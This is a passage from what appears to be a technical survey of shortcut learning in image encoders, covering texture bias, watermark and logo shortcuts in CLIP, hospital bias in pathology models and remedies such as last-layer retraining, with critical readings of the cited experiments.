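The best-known claim about natural shortcuts, that networks recognize objects by texture rather than shape, comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make pictures with conflicting cues, such as an aeroplane's outline with a clock's texture. Convolutional networks trained with ImageNet labels tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to name the one that supplied the shape.

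One reason to expect the same of contrastive training is that two small crops of a dog usually both contain fur, but often neither contains the dog's outline. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' terms, cropping leaves the fur as content and turns much of the outline into style.

Two papers from 2020 compared networks trained with and without labels. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found that the training objective and the architecture each had a small effect on texture bias, and augmentation had a much larger one. Milder cropping, combined with colour distortion, noise and blur, made networks rely more on shape. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos and colleagues found that self-supervised convolutional networks shared the supervised networks'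 preference for texture and made similar errors on individual images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They point out that the "texture" in the cue-conflict pictures also included colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Forcing a choice between conflicting cues is also a problem, because a network may favour the more conspicuous cue even if it hardly depends on that cue in ordinary photographs.

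They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut photographs into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disturb the overall shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disturb the shape of the parts as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the same 800 photographs into 16 categories. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category from a list of names instead of silhouettes. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

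| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

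Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while the 6×6 shuffle reduced it by nearly three-quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on *local shape*, the contours of an object's parts.

The two treatments differed in strength, however. By the researchers' own measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape signal. The shuffle also creates artificial edges between the pieces. A network could therefore lose more accuracy to the shuffle even if it relied on both cues equally. The photographs were also easy, since a ResNet-50 had classified most of them with high confidence. Comparing networks on the same treatment is safer than comparing treatments, although some modern augmentations resemble the shuffle and may have prepared networks for it.

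Even with that caution, the training recipe made a large difference between the two ResNet-50s, which have the same architecture. The modern recipe, with stronger augmentation and regularization and a longer schedule, more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the 6×6 shuffle. The recipe helped some architectures more than others, and some other convolutional networks remained very sensitive to local shape.

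CLIP came closest to the human results, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that matching images to captions may favour high-level concepts over low-level cues. But CLIP is the only contrastively trained network in the comparison, and it learned from a much larger and more varied collection of images. DeiT, which was trained on ordinary labels, came within three percentage points of it on every treatment. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a contrastive objective makes a network's results more like people's.

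The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the same simple augmentations on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. The networks trained on photographs relied on local shape more than the other groups did, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial or satellite images relied more on texture. Fields and residential areas have distinctive textures but no standard outline, so texture may be a valid feature in aerial images.

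Masked training can also make an encoder more sensitive to surface appearance. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) trained a masked autoencoder on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and tested it at intervals. Accuracy on ordinary photographs kept rising, but accuracy on style-transferred versions peaked partway through training, then declined. They attribute the decline to a growing reliance on texture, which helps fill in a hidden patch from its surroundings. Style transfer also changes colour, so the result doesn't isolate texture. They argue that contrastive methods have the same weakness, but this experiment tested only masked reconstruction.

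The choice between labels and view matching seems to be a minor cause of texture bias. Augmentation, including cropping, and the training images have larger effects. Architecture is harder to assess because newer architectures usually come with newer training recipes. With a modern recipe, the ResNet-50 came close to the ViT on the 6×6 shuffle. Separating the objective from the cropping is also somewhat artificial in contrastive training, because the crops determine what the network has to match.

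### The carton watermark

The watermark in the dogs and cats example has a real counterpart in ImageNet. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many training photographs in the "carton" class have Chinese text across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the class's validation photographs has such text. A ResNet-50 trained with labels recognized only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy across all classes.

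Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a prediction, highlighted the text. But the text lies on top of the box, so the maps could not show whether the network was using the text or the box. Li and colleagues therefore made a new test set, ImageNet-W, by overlaying every validation photograph with semi-transparent Chinese text that repeats the word for "shortcut" three times. If a network recognizes *more* cartons when text partly covers them, it must be treating the text as evidence of a carton.

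The table compares supervised networks with several kinds of pretrained encoder. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, and SEER is a self-supervised model trained on a billion Instagram images. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the text.

| Network | Pretraining | Use of ImageNet labels | All classes | Cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | Full training | −26.7 | +40 |
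| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | Linear probe | −20.7 | +44 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | Full training | −6.7 | +26 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | Linear probe | −16.0 | +22 |
| ViT-B/16 | Masked autoencoder | Fine-tuning | −4.6 | +24 |
| RegNet | None | Full training | −14.1 | +32 |
| RegNet | SEER | Fine-tuning | −6.5 | +18 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP | None | −4.4 | +12 |

Every network recognized more cartons with the text than without it. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation photographs, so a gain of 44 percentage points is 22 photographs and a gain of 12 is six. The differences among the three ViT-B/16 networks are one or two photographs.

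In the MoCo v3 rows, the encoder was pretrained without labels and then frozen, so it must have represented the text in a form that a linear probe could use. The probe then learned from the labels to associate the text with cartons, which pretraining without labels did not prevent. For the masked autoencoder and SEER, fine-tuning with labels could have changed the encoder, so their results provide weaker evidence about pretraining.

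CLIP, by contrast, classified the photographs without any training on ImageNet's labels, so it probably learned the association from its own pretraining data. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton photographs in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and a CLIP model trained on LAION gained the same 12 points. When they repeated the test on a newer set with only ten cartons, neither of these two CLIP models recognized more cartons with the text, although both assigned "carton" a higher probability.

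The drop in accuracy across all classes is harder to interpret. In the supervised ResNet-50, the text raised the average probability of "carton" by 7.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 26.7, so most of the new errors must have been predictions of other classes. In CLIP, the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. Text across the middle of a photograph also obscures the object, and the effect depends on what the text looks like. When Li and colleagues printed the Chinese numerals from one to six instead, the ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell by 6.1 points and its accuracy on cartons rose by 22. With the first twelve letters of the Latin alphabet, overall accuracy fell by 5.5 points and accuracy on cartons rose by 4. The network seems to respond most to dense characters like those on the original photographs.

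A watermark like this is too rare to saturate a contrastive loss. Suppose it appeared on every carton photograph and nowhere else, so that about one image in 1,000 carried it. It would add only about 0.011 bits to the mutual information between views. The watermark would rule out nearly all the negatives for a carton photograph, but its absence would rule out almost none for the other 999 images in every 1,000, so an encoder would still need many other features. The harm in ImageNet-W comes later, when a classifier uses an irrelevant feature that the encoder has kept alongside the useful ones.

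Li and colleagues also tested the ViT-B/16 networks on other shortcuts. Swapping an object's background for one from a random class, instead of one from the same class, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points for MoCo v3, 5.4 for the supervised network and 4.5 for the masked autoencoder. On style-transferred images, MoCo v3 reached 13.3% accuracy, while the other two reached about 18.5%. MoCo v3 did worst on both tests, but it was also the only one with a frozen encoder, so the contrastive objective may not be responsible.

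Reducing one natural shortcut can strengthen another. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images, which discourage the use of texture, gained 52 points on cartons with text, while the ordinary network gained 40. Style transfer changes a photograph's texture but leaves the outlines of the characters legible, and sometimes makes them clearer. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a theory of when such trade-offs occur. Accuracy tests can't show which parts of two images make their representations similar. Kauffmann and colleagues examined this question in SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP.

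### Hospitals and scanners in pathology models

In pathology, every image carries traces of the hospital that prepared it, which are irrelevant but shared between crops. Pathology foundation models are encoders trained on small tiles from scanned tissue slides, usually without labels and often with methods from the DINO family. Hospitals differ in how they cut, stain and scan their samples, so two crops of one tile share these traits as well as the tissue. If a collection came in equal parts from 34 hospitals, the hospital would account for about 5 bits of the information the crops share, while the difference between tumour and healthy tissue would account for at most 1 bit.

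De Jong and colleagues tested ten public models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). They plotted the representations and found that tiles grouped more strongly by hospital than by tissue or cancer type. They also compared how strongly cancer type and hospital determined each tile's 50 nearest neighbors, and cancer type had the stronger influence in only one model, Virchow2. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, classifiers could identify the hospital with 93–99% accuracy from the representations of nine of the ten models. The hospital signal also affected diagnosis, because many classification errors came from confusion with a different type of tissue from the same hospital.

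A larger benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes. Its robustness index uses a different scale, which *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) sets out. For each tile $i$, the benchmark finds the nearest neighbours, leaving out those from the same physical source. It counts the neighbours with the same biological class but a different hospital, $SO_i$, and those with a different class but the same hospital, $OS_i$. The index is

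$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i+OS_i)}$$

The index excludes neighbours that match on both properties or on neither, because they can't show which property brought the tiles together. If 30 of the remaining neighbours match on biology and 10 on hospital, the index is 0.75. An index of 1 means that all the remaining neighbours match on biology.

Kömen and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, scored 20 models between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*. In the weakest model, neighbours of the wrong type from the same hospital outnumbered neighbours of the right type from other hospitals. Even in the strongest, about one informative neighbour in eight was of the wrong type. They also adjusted the stain colours to a common standard and then corrected the representations for differences between hospitals, but performance still dropped from one hospital to another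 after both corrections.

In PathoROB, models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692, but more data may not be enough. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a controlled study of identical slides digitized on different scanners, in which neither model size nor pretraining scale reliably predicted robustness. The two results may differ because a very large collection can still come from only a few hospitals. If so, the correlation in PathoROB may partly reflect the variety of the data.

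In the same study, changing the scanner left the models' ability to rank cases largely intact but shifted their calibration, or how well the predicted probabilities matched the true rates. The usual accuracy measures may not detect this shift. For example, a model might still rank a cancerous slide above a healthy one but give both lower probabilities, so a clinic that acted only on probabilities above a fixed threshold could miss the cancer.

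An encoder that scores highly for predicting the hospital may not have lost information about the tissue. The hospital can also be relevant to a diagnosis, since different hospitals treat different patients. Changing the views gives better evidence that they are part of the problem. SPECTRA, the fine-tuning method in the 2026 paper, uses images of the same piece of tissue from different scanners and with different stains as positive pairs, so the scanner and stain no longer help to match the views, while the tissue still does. Training small added components on these pairs, without labels, made existing pathology models more robust and improved their performance on later tasks. The method needs images of the same tissue from several scanners and with several stains, which an ordinary collection of slides doesn't provide.

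## Text labels and logos in image–text pretraining, and what classifiers inherit

CLIP uses a caption as the second view of an image instead of another crop. Only features that help match images with captions can lower the network's loss, so caption writers unintentionally determine what it learns.

### What a caption rewards

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, give the example of a photograph with two captions. One mentions a couple of boats and a red car, and the other mentions the boats and a car on a street. An encoder trained with only the second caption gains nothing from representing the car's colour. Even with both captions, it would gain nothing from representing details that neither mentions, such as the number of windows in a building behind the car.

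If a photograph shows a truck with a company's name on it, the caption may well contain that name too, so learning to read the name helps CLIP find the right caption. Picking the right caption from a batch of 32,768 pairs takes at most 15 bits of information, and an unusual name could supply most of them.

Bleeker and colleagues also state a theorem that contrastive training with several captions per image never produces a representation containing everything the captions describe. They argue that each training step matches the image with one caption, and a *minimal sufficient* encoder for that caption drops whatever only the others describe. This seems too strong. The encoder receives only the image, whichever caption it is paired with, and is trained on all the captions over time. If one caption mentions a red car, an encoder that dropped the car's colour would do worse whenever that caption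 came up. Their experiments are better evidence that a network can fail to learn what its training captions describe.

### Matching numbers on images and captions

The researchers overlaid a meaningless number in handwritten MNIST digits at the top of each image and appended the same digits to the end of each of its captions. They did this after augmentation so that no crop could remove the number. They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model and trained a much smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models used two datasets with five captions per image, Flickr30k and MS-COCO.

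Both models were tested on retrieval, which means finding the right captions for an image and the right image for a caption. The score, out of 600, is the sum of six percentages that measure how often a correct answer appears in the top one, five and ten results in each direction. When every training image had its own number and the test images had numbers too, both models scored perfectly. The table lists the scores on test images without numbers, alongside the scores expected from guessing.

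| Collection and model | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, CLIP | 543.5 | 436.2 | 3.2 |
| Flickr30k, VSE++ | 409.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| MS-COCO, CLIP | 447.5 | 149.4 | 0.6 |
| MS-COCO, VSE++ | 363.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

VSE++ learned nothing that helped it match ordinary images and captions. CLIP performed worse after fine-tuning than before, so the numbers displaced abilities it already had. Two attempted remedies recovered only part of the loss.

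A control experiment rules out the possibility that the digits hurt performance by covering something important. When the researchers put numbers only on the images or only on the captions, so that the numbers could not help with matching, CLIP's scores did not fall, and VSE++ lost a little only when the numbers were on the captions. The researchers also tried drawing the numbers at random from a limited range, so that several pairs in a batch could share one. The wider the range, the worse both models did on images without numbers. When every pair carried the same number, CLIP was unaffected. These results follow the pattern of the RandBit experiments, which paired two crops of an image instead of an image and a caption.

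Retrieval is a stricter test than a linear probe because it compares the output vectors directly, so CLIP's outputs might still contain the original features in a form that a new classifier could use. A unique number on every pair is also a worst case. Some web images carry a product code that their captions repeat, but most do not, and the network needs other features to match those images to their captions.

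### Captions as bags of words

A caption can also contain information that the network doesn't need. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether models distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Their benchmark has more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model chooses between a correct relation and the same relation with its objects swapped. In another, it matches two properties to the right objects, such as a crouched cat and an open door. Guessing gives 50% on both. CLIP scored 63% on relations and 62% on properties. BLIP and X-VLM, which combine contrastive matching with other training tasks, reached 88% and 87% on properties, although BLIP was near chance on many relations.

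The researchers then gave each model a correct caption along with four scrambled versions. They conclude that models have little or no preference for the correct order. This understates CLIP's preference, since it chose the correct caption 46% of the time on MS-COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, while guessing would give 20%. Other models did much worse, and one fell below chance.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain the weakness as a shortcut. Because a training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, a network can usually ignore order without increasing its loss. If a batch did contain such a pair, a network that ignored order could not tell the captions apart, and its loss on them would rise by one bit.

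To support this, they shuffled all the words in the captions and repeated the standard retrieval tests. On MS-COCO, the share of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 50.3% to 34.1%, and BLIP's fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. They describe the losses as marginal, though CLIP's was about a third. Part of the loss may come from the strangeness of shuffled text, but a model can evidently keep most of its retrieval accuracy without word order.

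Changing the negatives is a more direct test of the explanation. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with similar images in the same batch and extra negative captions made by swapping nouns, adjectives or verb phrases. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations, from 62% to 71% on properties, and from 46% to 86% on choosing the correct order for MS-COCO captions. Performance on ordinary tasks barely fell. So CLIP can learn about order when the matching task requires it. The 86% figure probably overstates how much it learned about pictures, since scrambled captions are often ungrammatical and a text encoder could give them low scores without using the image.

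The later paper *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) suggests a narrower diagnosis, which is that the problem lies, as its title states, in the comparison between image and text rather than within either one. If that is right, the vectors may contain information about order that the cosine similarity between them does not use. A failed matching test would then be poor evidence of *feature suppression*.

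### Animals in unusual places

Backgrounds are a more familiar shortcut, and captions may encourage models to use them. A caption for a polar bear may not mention the snow, but if most photographs with "polar bear" in the caption show snow, the snow helps the model match the caption to the right photograph.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a dataset called CounterAnimal to measure this. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP model on the photographs and kept, for each animal, the backgrounds on which it did best and worst, if the gap was more than five percentage points. This left 45 kinds of animal and about 13,000 photographs. The model recognized 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of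 those on grass.

The table gives average accuracy for several vision transformers. The CLIP models chose among the 1,000 ImageNet class names without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Training data | Easy background | Hard background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CLIP (used to select the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | OpenAI's pairs | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
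| ViT-B/32, supervised | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | OpenAI's pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | OpenAI's pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | DataComp-1B, a filtered collection | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP depends on these backgrounds more than networks trained on ImageNet do. This comparison is weakened because they selected backgrounds on which a CLIP model had done badly, and other CLIP models are likely to share some of its mistakes. A dataset built from the errors of an ImageNet network might have favoured CLIP. The ImageNet networks also lost accuracy, so some of the photographs may be hard for reasons unrelated to the background. Comparisons among CLIP models are safer. Accuracy dropped less for larger models and for models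 trained on filtered data, but more training data alone did not reliably help.

The same paper has a theorem about linear encoders trained with a simplified contrastive loss. If the background almost always matches the label in training and is prominent enough compared with the animal, the model misclassifies at least about half of the images in which background and animal conflict. In a related experiment, each of nine classes had its own background colour in 80% of its training images. Fine-tuning with captions made CLIP no more robust to the colour than fine-tuning with labels, even when the captions named the colour.

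Two later papers question what CounterAnimal measures. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the gaps cannot come from backgrounds alone. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to find the cause of each error. They grouped similar patches of an image, prevented CLIP from attending to one group at a time, and recorded how far the similarity to the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most influential patches lay mainly outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share they traced to the background was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Far more errors came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

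This method can miss the influence of a background. If the model can't quite distinguish a polar bear from other bears, snow may lead it to answer "polar bear". On grass, it may name another bear based on the animal itself. The most influential patches would then lie on the animal, even though the change of background caused the error.

In controlled tests, changing the background has a large effect on CLIP's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Editing can alter the object or leave visible traces, so the background may not account for the whole drop. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a similar effect on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines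 the same birds with different backgrounds. CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, so the background influenced its answers but did not fully determine them.

### Tracing a similarity to pairs of patches

Researchers found all these shortcuts by guessing what a model might use and then testing that guess. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used a method that doesn't need a guess. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small changes in its handler's posture and expression, as the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts.

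Kauffmann and colleagues wanted to know why an encoder $\Phi$ gives two images similar representations. They measured similarity by the dot product of the two vectors. An existing technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), takes one output number and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. This gives every patch of the image a share of the output. The extension to pairs of images, BiLRP, multiplies the shares:

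$$\mathrm{BiLRP}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

For each output $k$, the symbol $\otimes$ means that every patch's share in one image is multiplied by every patch's share in the other.

Suppose an encoder has two outputs, which are 3 and 1 for one X-ray and 2 and 2 for another. The similarity is $3\times2+1\times2=8$. In the first X-ray, LRP traces 2 units of the first output to a printed label and 1 to the lungs. In the second, it traces the first output entirely to a label. The pair of labels therefore contributes $2\times2=4$, half of the similarity, and the lungs paired with the label contribute $1\times2=2$. If the second output comes entirely from the lungs in both images, the pair of lungs contributes the remaining 2.

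BiLRP's results depend on the rules used to divide up the similarity score, and the published pictures show only selected pairs of images. The method is most useful for suggesting possible shortcuts, which researchers can then test by changing the images.

### Labels on chest X-rays

The first case simulates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had few scans of infected patients. Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 scans from a public GitHub collection drawn from many sources. Of the GitHub scans, 342 showed COVID-19. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to detect the disease on top of the encoder PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions.

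Its balanced accuracy, which gives infected and uninfected patients equal weight, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan in the test set correctly. On the GitHub scans, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it misclassified 10 of the 25 scans from patients without COVID-19 as positive (40%). With so few scans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

BiLRP traced the similarity between scans of infected patients to writing on the images. Relevance maps showed that the classifier also relied on this writing. It treated marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19, and most of the uninfected scans in the training set were NIH scans with such marks. Uninfected GitHub scans had different marks, which may be why the classifier so often misclassified them.

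The data here are at least as suspect as the learning method, to which Kauffmann and colleagues mainly attribute such failures. All the training scans of infected patients came from GitHub, while 94% of those of uninfected patients came from the NIH. A classifier that called every GitHub scan infected and every other scan uninfected would reach a balanced accuracy of 82.1% on the test set. PubMedCLIP made the marks easy to use, but using them would have improved almost any classifier's accuracy on the combined dataset. The paper doesn't report the result with a different encoder, which would help separate the two causes.

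### Garbage trucks and people holding fish

The second set of cases does compare encoders. The researchers took ResNet-50 versions of CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, along with a network trained on ImageNet labels, and trained linear classifiers on their features to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish in ImageNet.

Many ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner. In the pairs the researchers examined, CLIP rated the images as similar because of the logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins did so because of the truck. The researchers then added such a logo to every test photograph, so that the logo no longer indicated a garbage truck. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people and reweighted the classes to reduce the link between people and particular fish. The last column gives accuracy on fish photographs without people.

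| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is fairly convincing. The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points, or 18 of the 400 test photographs, and the other encoders' accuracy by at most 0.6 points. With logos on every photograph, 55% of CLIP's errors were photographs misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

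The fish result is less clear. People often pose with the fish they have caught, and BiLRP traced the similarities to the person in all three encoders trained without class labels. CLIP responded to the face, SimCLR and Barlow Twins to the body. Barlow Twins did worse on photographs with people than on those without, but SimCLR did equally badly on both, so the people may have little to do with its lower accuracy. The errors give some evidence that people influenced the predictions. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified photographs with people, they chose one of the six fish most often photographed with a person more than 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels.

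SimCLR's encoder still represented the fish in photographs with people, though perhaps less prominently than the person. Its classifier identified 78.6% of the fish in these photographs, while guessing among the sixteen kinds would give about 6%. Kauffmann and colleagues describe the fish features as suppressed, but the classifier results do not support this if "suppressed" means absent from the representation.

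The researchers attribute the difference between encoders to what each training task rewards. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle survives most crops and so helps with matching, while a logo in the corner is often cropped out. CLIP learns to match images with captions, which often relate to the text in a picture or the person in it. This agrees with the theory that the views determine what an encoder keeps, but CLIP also learned from a different collection of images, which could explain the difference instead. Training separate encoders with each method on the same images would help show whether the task or the data is responsible.

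### How classifiers inherit a shortcut

Engineers reuse encoders because pretraining is expensive, and every classifier built on an encoder starts from the same vectors. In the X-ray case, the link is explicit. The classifier was a support vector machine, which scores a new scan $x$ by comparing it with the training scans $x_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x_i)+\theta$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $\theta$ come from training the classifier, but the similarities come from the encoder. If two scans are similar mainly because of their text labels, that similarity affects the diagnosis. A classifier for another disease would use the same similarities. Kauffmann's institute, BIFOLD, warned that the problem could spread this way when it announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

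The logo will not harm every classifier built on the encoder. The truck classifier made errors because it relied on the logo, which was associated with one kind of truck in its training data. A road-sign classifier built on the same encoder might not use the logo. But if the encoder has lost a feature completely, every classifier that needs that feature will fail, whatever its training data.

Image-reading chatbots may inherit shortcuts too. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones built on CLIP-type encoders, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA, by asking them to choose among 20 animal names for each CounterAnimal photograph. From the easy backgrounds to the hard ones, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7% for MiniGPT4 and from 40.1% to 30.1% for LLaVA. The language models may also have added errors, so the drops can't be attributed to the encoders alone.

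Ordinary test sets rarely expose an inherited shortcut because engineers usually make these sets by setting aside part of the data collected for training. If garbage trucks have logos in the training images, they also have them in the test images, so using the logo raises the test score. CLIP was the most accurate of the four encoders on the original trucks. It fell behind the supervised network only when every truck had a logo. For the X-rays, the overall accuracy of 88.6% hid the errors on GitHub scans, and finding them by accuracy alone required knowing each scan's source.

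The same paper gives an example from factory inspection that involves no contrastive training. A simple detector called D2Neighbors compares a photograph of a product, pixel by pixel, with photographs of flawless ones. It worked well when the researchers shrank the test photographs the same way as the training photographs. When they switched to a better shrinking method, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The detector had relied partly on fine pixel-level noise that the better method smoothed away, and tests with the old method could not have revealed this.

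### Retraining the last layer

Engineers may be able to repair a classifier without changing the encoder, depending on what information the encoder has kept. Suppose a classifier's training set contains dogs with one photo agency's watermark and cats with another's. The encoder outputs two numbers. The first is 3 for the dog agency's watermark and −3 for the cat agency's, and the second is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The classifier should output 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The smallest weights that fit the training set are 0.3 for the watermark and 0.1 for the animal. For a dog with the cat agency's watermark, the output is $-0.9+0.1=-0.8$, so the classifier labels it a cat.

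The engineers can fix this by retraining the two weights on photographs that mix animals and agencies. The weights become 0 and 1, and every answer is right. If the encoder had output only the number for the watermark, no choice of weights would help.

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued for this repair in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). On Waterbirds and similar benchmarks, they retrained only the last layer on a small set of examples in which the background no longer predicted the class. This worked about as well as more elaborate methods that train the whole network. However, their networks had learned from labels to classify birds, so training had already favored features that represent the bird.

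The truck experiment suggests that CLIP's encoder is often repairable in the same way. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. With five channels removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% with logos on all of them. The encoder must therefore have already contained enough information about the trucks to classify them. Removing 20 channels lowered both figures to 81.2%, presumably because some of those channels did more than detect text.

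The experiments with planted shortcuts show that retraining the last layer can fail. A linear probe is a retrained last layer, and in Tian and colleagues' videos it identified the digit little better than chance when the two views used in pretraining had shared a background.

Even when the encoder has kept the intended feature, retraining needs examples that separate it from the shortcut. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a deliberately severe test in which the training photographs include no such examples. Each classifier learns to tell two similar animals apart using photographs in which each animal always appears with its own type of background, and most of the test photographs reverse the pairing. The labels fit the background as well as they fit the animal, so the outcome depends on how prominent each one is in the representation. The X-ray classifier's training set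 did include such examples, 168 uninfected GitHub scans, but they made up only 6% of its uninfected scans.

The usual argument for working on the last layer is that it takes less computation. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) points out that tuning an entire pretrained model takes a lot of time and computing power and can leave it too specialized for other uses. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to correct the encoder so that engineers don't have to repeat the repair for every new classifier. But a correction that suits one classifier can harm another. Removing an encoder's text channels makes it better at recognizing garbage trucks with misleading logos, but would probably make it worse at reading the name on a delivery van.

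## Ways to stop a shortcut from crowding out other features

Retraining the last layer cannot bring back a feature that the encoder has lost, so remedies for feature suppression have to change the encoder or its training. Engineers who know the shortcut can often make it useless for finding the partner, for example with colour distortion, negatives from the same video or tissue images from different scanners. Under the InfoMin principle, they remove everything that a later task does not need, but they have to know the task. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that work without knowing the shortcut or the task.

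### Training a lens to hide easy features

Matthias Minderer and colleagues assumed that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest ones for an opponent to spoil. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, they placed a small image-editing network, the *lens*, in front of the encoder. The encoder trains on the edited image $L(x)$ to lower the training loss, while the lens trains to raise that loss without changing the image much. The lens minimizes

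$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}=-\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i-L(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of changing a pixel. After training, the encoder processes each image both with and without the lens, and the two outputs together form the representation. A later classifier can therefore still use the shortcut.

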